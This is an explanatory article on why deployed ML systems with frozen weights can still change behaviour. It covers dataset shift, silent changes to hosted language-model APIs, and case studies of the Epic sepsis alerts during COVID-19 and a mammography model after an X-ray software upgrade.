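# Why frozen model weights do not guarantee stable deployed behaviour

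## What stays fixed and what can change

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on many examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. A model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may need only a few dozen weights, while a large language model, which writes text by predicting one word fragment after another, has billions. A model is frozen, or "locked" in the language of medical regulators, if the developer releases it after training and leaves the weights unchanged.

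Test results for a model may not hold for as long as it is in use, even if its weights never change, because hospitals and companies don't use weights by themselves. They use a deployed system, which is the frozen model together with everything that shapes its inputs and outputs: data feeds, thresholds, instructions, tools, serving software and users. Freezing the weights still appeals to people who have to approve these systems, because testing is slow and expensive and freezing seems to make retesting unnecessary.

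### The parts of a deployed system

A simple formula describes a single use of such a system:

*output = F(w, x, p, k, s, t)*

Here *w* stands for the weights and *x* for the input, such as a patient's laboratory results or a user's question. The instructions, *p*, are mainly the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before the user's messages. The tools, *k*, include web search and the scaffold, the program around a language model that splits tasks, calls tools and feeds results back. The serving software, *s*, is the code and hardware that turn a request into model input, run the weights and interpret the output. The decision threshold, *t*, is the score above which the system acts, for example by raising an alert or recalling a patient. Not every system has all six. A sepsis model has no system prompt, and a chatbot may have no thresholds apart from those inside its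 safety filters.

Freezing the model fixes *w* and nothing else. The output still depends on the other five.

When a provider runs a language model on its own computers, it can change many parts of the system besides the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists system prompts, document retrieval, misuse classifiers, sampling settings, hardware and serving software, and notes that providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the model name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, promises fixed weights for each model name but warns that updates to the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior".

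Providers can also deliberately create large differences. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public product, has safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has those safeguards lifted in some areas. A question about a software flaw can therefore be answered by Opus 4.8 in Fable 5 and by the shared model in Mythos 5. A tester who examined only Mythos 5 would learn little about what Fable 5 users see on those topics.

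### Dataset shift

Operators can decide when to edit a system prompt or move a threshold, but they don't control how the input *x* from patients or users will change over time. A separate body of research therefore studies changes in the input. Its central term is dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or validate a model and the data the model now receives.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), is the standard short account of dataset shift in medicine. They use the term only when a mismatch between development and deployment data makes the system underperform. Applying it to any such mismatch is more practical, because people have to find a difference before they can tell whether it does harm. Their leading example is a sepsis model that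 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020, when COVID-19 had changed both its patients and what a fever was likely to indicate. They add that many causes are subtler, and they group the common ones into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour.

The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes varied cases of dataset shift. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when new data management software began to record identical measurements in a slightly different way. When American coders moved from one edition of the International Classification of Diseases to the next, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% in claims data for more than 18 million adults. An algorithm for rheumatoid arthritis that ranked patients very well at a university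 hospital did much worse at a public safety-net hospital. In one analysis of hospital records, the time at which a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more predictive than the result for up to 86% of tests. A hospital that reorganised its ordering routine could therefore change such a model's scores even if its patients were no sicker.

Statisticians classify shifts by which probabilities change. Here *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome the model tries to predict. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the usual three definitions, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same division to large general-purpose models.

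**Covariate shift** occurs when the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, changes but the probability of the outcome given a particular input, *P(Y | X)*, stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, when the diagnostic logic is the same for both groups. For language models, the inputs are prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares real prompts over time, between user groups and across regions, using 81 models trained on a total of 4.68 million prompts. People's use changed considerably over time, which affected how well models trained on earlier prompts performed on later ones.

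**Label shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, *P(Y)*, while what cases and non-cases look like, *P(X | Y)*, stays the same. For example, when a diagnostic model is used during an outbreak, many more patients are sick, but each looks like the sick patients of last year. The same kind of shift could affect a language model that a bank uses to flag fraudulent messages. If a criminal gang moves on to other targets, fraudulent messages become rarer but read as they did before.

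**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and outcome, *P(Y | X)*. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Older tests came back positive almost exclusively during a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive ones are positive in a variety of conditions, so a "positive troponin" in the record no longer means the same thing. Similarly, the right answer to a request for a short program may change when the maintainers of a software library rename a function, because code that uses the old name fails. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tests for this problem with 150 program runs for each pairing of a model with a library version. A model whose training ended before a release may have had little training data on the functions that release introduced.

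Real shifts usually involve more than one type of change. Within weeks, COVID-19 changed who was in hospital, how common various illnesses were and what symptoms indicated.

### What a fixed test can and cannot promise

Label shift is the easiest of the three to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of people who have a disease, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of people who don't. Both figures depend on the threshold, because lowering it catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The threshold stays fixed, and 1,000 people take the test in each of two places.

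| Per 1,000 people | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The last row, the positive predictive value, is what a doctor who receives an alert cares about. It falls by more than two thirds although the test is identical. An alert multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed number, here 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, so lower starting odds lead to lower odds after an alert. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, or a 47% probability of disease, while 1 to 49 becomes 8 to 49, or 14%. Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because the test does better on healthy people and there are now more of them. An operator who watched only accuracy would therefore think that things had improved.

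A system for spotting abnormal chest X-rays performed worse when deployed at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that 48.4% of the training images were abnormal, compared with 27.9% of those at the hospital. The system's F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is low if either is low, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. Prevalence probably explains only part of the drop. If sensitivity and positive predictive value were equal at the training set's prevalence, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced the score to about 0.74. The paper lists other possible causes, including different scanners and the extra clinical information available to the hospital's radiologists. Many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which made up 0.46% of the training examples.

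Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and these can be judged on both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases above non-cases. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The arthritis algorithm's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74. Calibration is how well the probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition. Statisticians summarise calibration by fitting a line of observed against predicted risk on a log-odds scale, where the ideal slope is 1 and the ideal intercept is 0.

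A model can lose calibration while keeping its discrimination. Guan and colleagues imagine a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, then adopted by a second hospital where 20% do. The odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 4 at the second, which is 2.25 times as high. If septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do non-septic patients, every patient's true odds at the second hospital are 2.25 times what the model calculates. A patient with an estimated risk of 10% has a true risk of 20%, and one with an estimated risk of 30% has a true risk of 49%. The ranking of patients does not change, so the AUROC does not change either. The calibration slope remains 1, but the intercept moves from 0 to about 0.8.

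This matters because people act when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. Suppose the second hospital sets its alarm to go off at an estimated risk of 30%. Staff believe they are responding to everyone whose risk is above 30%, but patients with a true risk of 30% to 49% don't trigger it. Lowering the threshold to an estimated 16% would restore the intended policy without changing the model's weights. Guan and colleagues describe a real case, a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination held steady for nine years while calibration worsened.

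The overall error rate can also change when the mix of users changes, even if the rate for each group stays the same. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of requests from one group of users and 10% of requests from another. When the first group sends 90% of the requests, the overall error rate is 2.8%. When each group sends half, it is 6%. More troubling, the overall rate can fall while the system gets worse for both groups. If the error rates rise to 3% and 12% while the first group's share grows from half to 90%, the overall rate falls from 6% to 3.9%, and a dashboard that shows only the total would show an improvement.

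### Weights, system or world

When users complain that a model has deteriorated, they may mean any of three things, which are often confused. The weights may have changed because someone retrained or replaced the model. The system around the weights may have changed, for example through a new system prompt, filter or threshold. Or the world may have changed, so that the same system now faces different patients, questions or facts. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to talk of drift in Claude by saying, "The model file never changes" (Willison, 2024). Clinton added that every copy ran the same software at an unchanged temperature, the setting that governs randomness. This rules out a change in the weights and much of what could have changed in the surrounding system, but not a change in the world.

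A system's operator can separate the three in several ways. It can compare the weights file with a stored copy and look up what its engineers changed. It can watch telemetry, the operating signals available without knowing outcomes, such as missing inputs, late data and the number of alerts. It can also run a drift detector, a statistical test that raises an alarm when inputs or outputs differ from those in a reference period. The operator cannot tell from these checks whether predictions have become less accurate. That requires outcomes, which arrive after a label delay, the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. The delay can be years for a cancer screening model. The most complete check is revalidation, which means retesting the deployed system against stated acceptance criteria after its first approval.

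A customer who reaches a model over the internet has far less information about what has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider serves the same model differently, from "product drift", in which the name comes to refer to another model or to none. Google openly introduced product drift in October 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Version drift is harder to establish. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test a year later. One OpenAI model, still available under its original dated name, still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. OpenAI's documents allow for infrastructure changes that alter outputs, but they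 record none in that period. Facchini could therefore show that the behaviour had changed, but not why. A change in the world is an unlikely explanation, since the pitch and the founders were the same both times.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in May 2026, with a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o as evaluator, and was exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. The researchers call a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in serving could also have produced the result, as could a small change in the format of the answers if the scoring code no longer recognised them. When Ristea and Mavroudis sent a fixed prompt to the same snapshot between March and May, the tag OpenAI uses to mark its backend configuration took 129 different values. However, a new tag does not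 prove new behaviour, and OpenAI does not publish the tag's precise meaning.

Outputs can also vary by chance. OpenAI (2023) told developers that even when the request, random seed and configuration tag all match, outputs will only "mostly be identical". A single odd answer is therefore weak evidence that the deployed system has changed, and detecting a change requires comparing many answers.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 online endpoints, the addresses at which customers' programs reach a hosted model, every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities returned for the next word fragment and found 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so instability is not universal. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to be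 the most stable. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) treat a hosted open-weight model as a "provider-specific, time-varying endpoint" rather than as the model its name suggests.

Chauvin and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a change to the model from a change to the infrastructure, so they asked providers which had changed. Two did not reply. Two others said they could not share details, and one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Facchini read provider documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. If a provider disclosed a change at all, it did so on a web page, never in the model's response.

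## Sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

The University of Michigan switched off the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020. Hundreds of hospitals used the same model, and its maker, Epic Systems, supplies electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reported that, at Michigan and elsewhere, daily alerts rose by 43% within weeks of the first COVID-19 case, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%.

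### How a score becomes an alert

Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs include demographic, laboratory, radiology and medication data (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee on clinical AI, described the score as the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours (Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

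The hospital decides which scores trigger an alert. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6. Staff therefore received alerts about patients whose estimated risk was quite low.

The weights did not change when the pandemic came, so retraining can't explain what happened in the spring of 2020. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes this first version of the model as having "static coefficients". Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began developing a replacement only in February 2021 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022).

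### Weak accuracy before the pandemic

The model performed poorly at Michigan even before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 (12%) of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

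Epic had developed the model without Michigan's data and with a different definition of sepsis, so these figures do not show a decline over time. Singh explained the difference in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

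The model's measured performance depends heavily on which scores are counted. Kamran and colleagues analysed 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data that doctors generated after they suspected sepsis.

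Epic objected that the Michigan validation was hypothetical and ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before deployment (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). However, results elsewhere were similar. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. The 0.63 at Michigan is therefore best understood as poor transfer to a new site under a stricter test. It is a pre-pandemic baseline, so it can't show how COVID-19 affected the model.

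### What happened to the alerts

Wong and colleagues collected scores from November 3, 2019 to April 25, 2020 at hospitals in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. For every hospital, they used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The counts are therefore of alerts the scores would have triggered under that rule, which may differ from the alerts staff at each hospital received. The researchers aligned the calendar weeks by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

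| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of inpatients triggering an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The headline figures compare two single weeks, which began 21 days before and 21 days after the first case. Each patient could trigger only one alert a day, so the number of alerts equals the number of inpatients multiplied by the share triggering an alert. The number of inpatients fell to 65% of its earlier level while the share triggering an alert grew to 2.19 times its earlier level, so alerts rose to about 1.43 times their earlier level (0.65 × 2.19).

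The share rose in two phases. Up to the second week after the first case, the number of inpatients fell by about a third and alerts rose by 9%, so the share rose mainly because there were fewer patients. In the following week, the number of inpatients fell by 3% while alerts rose by 31%.

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many relatively healthy patients. Their absence could raise the share of patients with alerts, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later week would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, well short of 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who filled the remaining beds. The share generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied more.

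### The pause at Michigan

Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, when nurses reported too many of them. Singh told Piatek that the levels "felt untenable". The hospital's alert counts rose at around the same time, which supports the nurses' reports. Published accounts of the decision cite excessive or spurious alerts, not a measured fall in accuracy.

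Pausing the alerts also meant losing the correct ones, but the earlier validation suggests that this loss was modest. Over ten and a half months, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about 17 a month. Those were the patients an alert was most likely to help. The monthly number may have been higher during the first wave, when hospitals were under strain.

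### A misread disease or sicker patients

One explanation for the extra alerts is that the model wrongly flagged COVID-19 patients as having sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives this explanation and calls the alerts "spurious". A model with fixed weights gives the same score to the same recorded signs, whatever disease causes them. If COVID-19 patients had signs that used to indicate bacterial sepsis, such as fever, their scores would rise even if they didn't have sepsis of that kind, which would be concept shift.

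The other explanation is that the model correctly flagged a sicker population. The patients who remained after hospitals cancelled elective surgery were more seriously ill on average. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many of them may have had sepsis, which viruses can also cause. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found virus-associated sepsis in 28.2% of stays with a positive COVID-19 test at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. In the first quarter of that period, 33.4% of patients with virus-associated sepsis died. The death rate for presumed bacterial sepsis was stable at 14.5%.

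Singh co-wrote both the letter that called the alerts spurious and the study of 24 hospitals, which appeared four months later. The study is more cautious. In it, Singh and coauthors write that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift" or from patients being sicker, and they acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

Alert counts can't show whether the model's accuracy changed, because they combine correct and false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were correct, or about 114. After the rise to 1,363 daily alerts, the correct share would be 8% if all 410 extra alerts were false and 38% if they were all correct. The counts also leave out patients with sepsis whose scores stayed below 6, so they can't show whether the model caught a larger or smaller share of cases.

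To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to link each patient's scores to a later diagnosis and a COVID-19 test result. They could then compare the share of patients with a given score, say 10, who developed sepsis before and after the virus arrived. If COVID-19 raised scores without a matching rise in sepsis risk, a score of 10 would correspond to a lower risk than before, especially among patients with COVID-19. If the patients were sicker, a score of 10 would correspond to the same risk as before, but more patients would reach it. Calculating the AUROC and the number of missed cases separately for patients with and without COVID-19 would show whether the model had also become worse at ranking patients by risk.

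Both explanations could be partly true. A separate study of nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022 found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The study only compared hospitals with each other, but it suggests that sicker patients could have generated both more correct alerts and more false ones.

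Even with linked records, the answer would depend on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model on 198,494 hospital encounters using three standard definitions. Sepsis occurred in 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% of encounters, depending on the definition, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A definition that requires blood cultures and antibiotics also depends on what doctors order, which may have changed during the pandemic. Researchers who counted only bacterial sepsis would classify a correct warning of viral sepsis as a false alarm.

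### The burden on staff

More alerts meant more work, whether or not the alerts were correct. Across the 24 hospitals, the average rose from about 40 alerts per hospital per day to 57. If the number of nurses on duty stayed the same, each nurse had 43% more alerts. If staffing fell in proportion to the number of patients, each had more than twice as many as before. Nurses also had sicker patients, which left less time for checking alerts.

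Too many alerts can lead staff to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. The study did not measure alert fatigue, so it can't show that nurses missed warnings or that patients suffered as a result. It does show that the potential workload grew sharply, and even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. Singh told Piatek that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. A correct alert might also have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

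A hospital therefore has reason to track alert volume as a separate problem from accuracy. It can count alerts the same day, long before anyone has reviewed the diagnoses, and it can raise the threshold or pause the alerts while it investigates. Raising the threshold reduces the workload but causes more missed cases, and it doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

### The model since 2020

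Michigan later turned the alerts back on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan was using the original model again before it switched to version 2 in November 2024. Version 2, which Epic had released in November 2022, combines many decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records.

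The 2026 validation covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. False alerts remained common. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, and at most 26% did elsewhere. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold that works at one hospital may be a poor choice at another.

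Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the 2021 study, trained version 2 on local records and ran it with frozen weights from March to August 2024, without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in its weekly performance, but those five and a half months did not include a shock like the arrival of COVID-19.

Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used version 2.

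## A breast screening model after the X-ray machines were updated

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial model called Mia on three years of stored X-ray images from breast screening in north-east Scotland. After the X-ray machines got new software, Mia flagged about three times as many women for recall, although nobody had updated Mia. The study also had later diagnoses and human readers' opinions of the same images. This evidence could help show whether a model had become less accurate or its patients had become sicker, which the sepsis model's alert counts from 24 hospitals could not.

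### How the screening worked

In the Scottish screening programme, two readers examine each woman's four mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). If they disagree, a third reader decides. The service recalls women with suspicious findings for further tests. The study covered 55,916 screens in the NHS Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. The service recalled 2,774 of the women (5.0%), and screening found 450 cancers. Another 156 were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

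Mia 2.0.1, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, gives each set of images a score between 0 and 1. Kheiron had trained it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's. All five machines in Grampian were Hologic Selenia Dimensions models, and the researchers knew of no differences between them when they began. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Dimensions. Mia scored the images long after the women's appointments, so its errors affected no patient.

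### From a bad threshold to a sudden jump

At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 26,671 women, or 47.7%. It would have caught 97.3% of the cancers, but only one in 61 of the women it recalled had cancer. Like the Epic model's weak results at Michigan, this was poor transfer to a new site rather than a change over time. A hospital would probably have noticed the problem in a trial run.

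The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 local screens with known results, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. Kheiron found that sensitivity and specificity were closest to equal at a threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers applied this threshold to each machine month by month, the recall rate was fairly steady, then jumped and stayed high. Monthly rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the jump and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it.

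Each image file has a header that records details such as the machine and its software version. The researchers used these headers to find that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. One machine got the upgrade around September 2016 and three others between February and May 2019. The fifth, a mobile unit, kept the old version throughout. A service-wide change, such as a new invitation policy, would have affected all the machines at once, so the staggered dates strongly suggest that the upgrade caused the jumps.

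### The first reader as a control

A change in the women screened can't explain the threefold rise in Mia's recalls. If the women screened after the upgrades had more suspicious-looking breasts, human readers should have recalled more of them too. Based on the published counts for the three years, the first reader recalled 5.5% of women before the upgrades and 4.9% after. The monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before and from 2.5% to 7.9% after. The later range is wider partly because some months had few screens, and the highest figure is 13 women out of 164. Cancer was also slightly rarer after the upgrades, at 0.64% of screens compared with 0.84%.

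The first reader is a better control than the second, who can see the first reader's opinion. But a human reader controls only for changes in the women. The first reader's steady recall doesn't prove that the images looked the same, because readers can adapt to differences in image processing, as Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025) note in *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*.

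Mackenzie and colleagues also describe how an upgrade could affect a model. Developers train nearly all mammography models on processed images, in which the machine's software has adjusted features such as contrast and edges for the human eye. Past updates have changed contrast, the appearance of the skin edge and the calibration of the automatic exposure control. The Scottish study could not show which changes in version 1.8 mattered, because no X-ray was processed by both versions.

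### Why good ranking did not help

Mia had a very good AUROC of 0.95. If an upgrade raises every score without changing their order, the AUROC stays the same, but more women cross a fixed threshold.

The recall figures fit this pattern. Before the upgrade, a score of 0.35 would have put a woman in roughly the top tenth. Afterwards a larger share of women scored that high, and Kheiron eventually had to set the threshold at 0.4319 to bring recall back down. A hospital that checked only the AUROC could have missed the problem.

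However, the 0.95 figure combines both software versions, and only 18% of the screens came after an upgrade, so it can't show that Mia ranked women equally well on version 1.8.

### The repair and what it cost

Kheiron set a threshold of 0.2712 for software version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The researchers tested both thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them.

| | Preset threshold | One threshold per version | First human reader |
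|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Cancers caught, out of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |
| Women recalled per cancer caught | 74 | 21 | 9 |

Compared with the preset threshold, the new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, partly because Kheiron's rule for choosing thresholds gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. In this group, women without cancer outnumbered those with it by 149 to 1, so a small loss of specificity meant many extra recalls. However, the table leaves out interval cancers, which routine screening had missed, and Mia flagged 47 of 138 of them.

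Two of the paper's authors worked for Kheiron, and one of them calculated the thresholds. University researchers measured the results in a secure system that Kheiron could not access, which makes the test more credible. De Vries and colleagues still call for independent checks of whether the thresholds work elsewhere with the same machines and software.

The main drawback of the repair is that each software version needs its own cancer cases. Kheiron used 118 for version 1.7 and 97 for version 1.8. The new version had so few that the researchers supplied 35 extra cases from the machine upgraded in 2016. They also stopped requiring a clear result three years later to count a woman as healthy. Grampian's screening found about 150 cancers a year, so collecting 97 would take about eight months even if every machine were upgraded on the same day. Meanwhile, the service would have to switch the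 model off or use a provisional threshold.

Pooling data between regions would help, but existing collections may have few images from any one version. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a dataset of about 40,000 mammography studies. Only 712 came from Selenia Dimensions machines with version 1.7 and 1,015 from version 1.8. At Grampian's rate of eight cancers per 1,000 screens, 1,015 studies would include about eight cancers.

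Recall rates offer a faster way to set a provisional threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader was recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the thresholds without changing the weights, aiming to bring the model's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The first reader's rate was then 4.7% at both services, and the model's fell to 6.7% at the first, which met the target, and 10.0% at the second, which did not.

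The London model's AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the problem was again mainly the threshold. But the human readers had also become more selective since 2016, especially at the second service. A first reader is therefore a better control for the months around an upgrade than for a gap of several years. Matching recall rates also doesn't show how many cancers the model misses.

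Grampian later used Mia in GEMINI, a prospective evaluation covering 10,889 women, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The University of Glasgow says the earlier study made GEMINI possible by showing that Mia needed tuning to local equipment.

### The same problem with other models and machines

The Scottish study tested one product in one region, but other research suggests the problem is common. In earlier images from five English services, Kelly and colleagues found that the Google model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the Lorad Selenia. Mia's case involved the same two Hologic machine models but another company's software.

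Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three models on Swedish images from GE and Philips machines. When they set a threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the model. When they set the threshold on Philips images and applied it to GE images, false positives fell by 39% to 78%, but the models detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers.

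An equipment change can therefore make a model miss cancers while its recall rate appears to improve. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a similar risk in 22,673 Swiss mammograms. They used ProFound AI, which scores images from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 23 for all machines, it flagged 23.5% of women on Siemens machines but only 5.0% on Philips machines, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found. Judged only by the number of women flagged, the model might have seemed to work best on the Philips machines.

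Separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE reduced the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. On the Philips machines, the model still missed eight of the 33 cancers. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to test the thresholds on fresh data, so these results may be optimistic. They suspect the model was trained on too few Philips images, and they conclude that hospitals may need to stop using a model on some machines. The Swiss model needed a lower threshold for Philips than for GE, but all three Swedish models needed a higher one, so a hospital can't work out the right correction from the manufacturer's name.

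New imaging software can also change how well a model ranks patients. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of breast lumps. They trained several models on measurements from the old software, then tested them on 385 patients whom a doctor had measured with both versions. Two models improved, with AUROCs rising from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934. A third model's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.847, and a new threshold would not restore its ranking. Because the patients were the same, the study isolates the effect of the software better than the Scottish study could.

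### Telling hospitals about equipment changes

The Scottish researchers learned of the upgrade's effect by examining old files. A hospital using a model to make decisions and the model's supplier both need to know before the upgrade. Mackenzie and colleagues call for clear disclosure of any change that affects how images look. They add that departments may need to stop using AI until they have confirmed that it still works.

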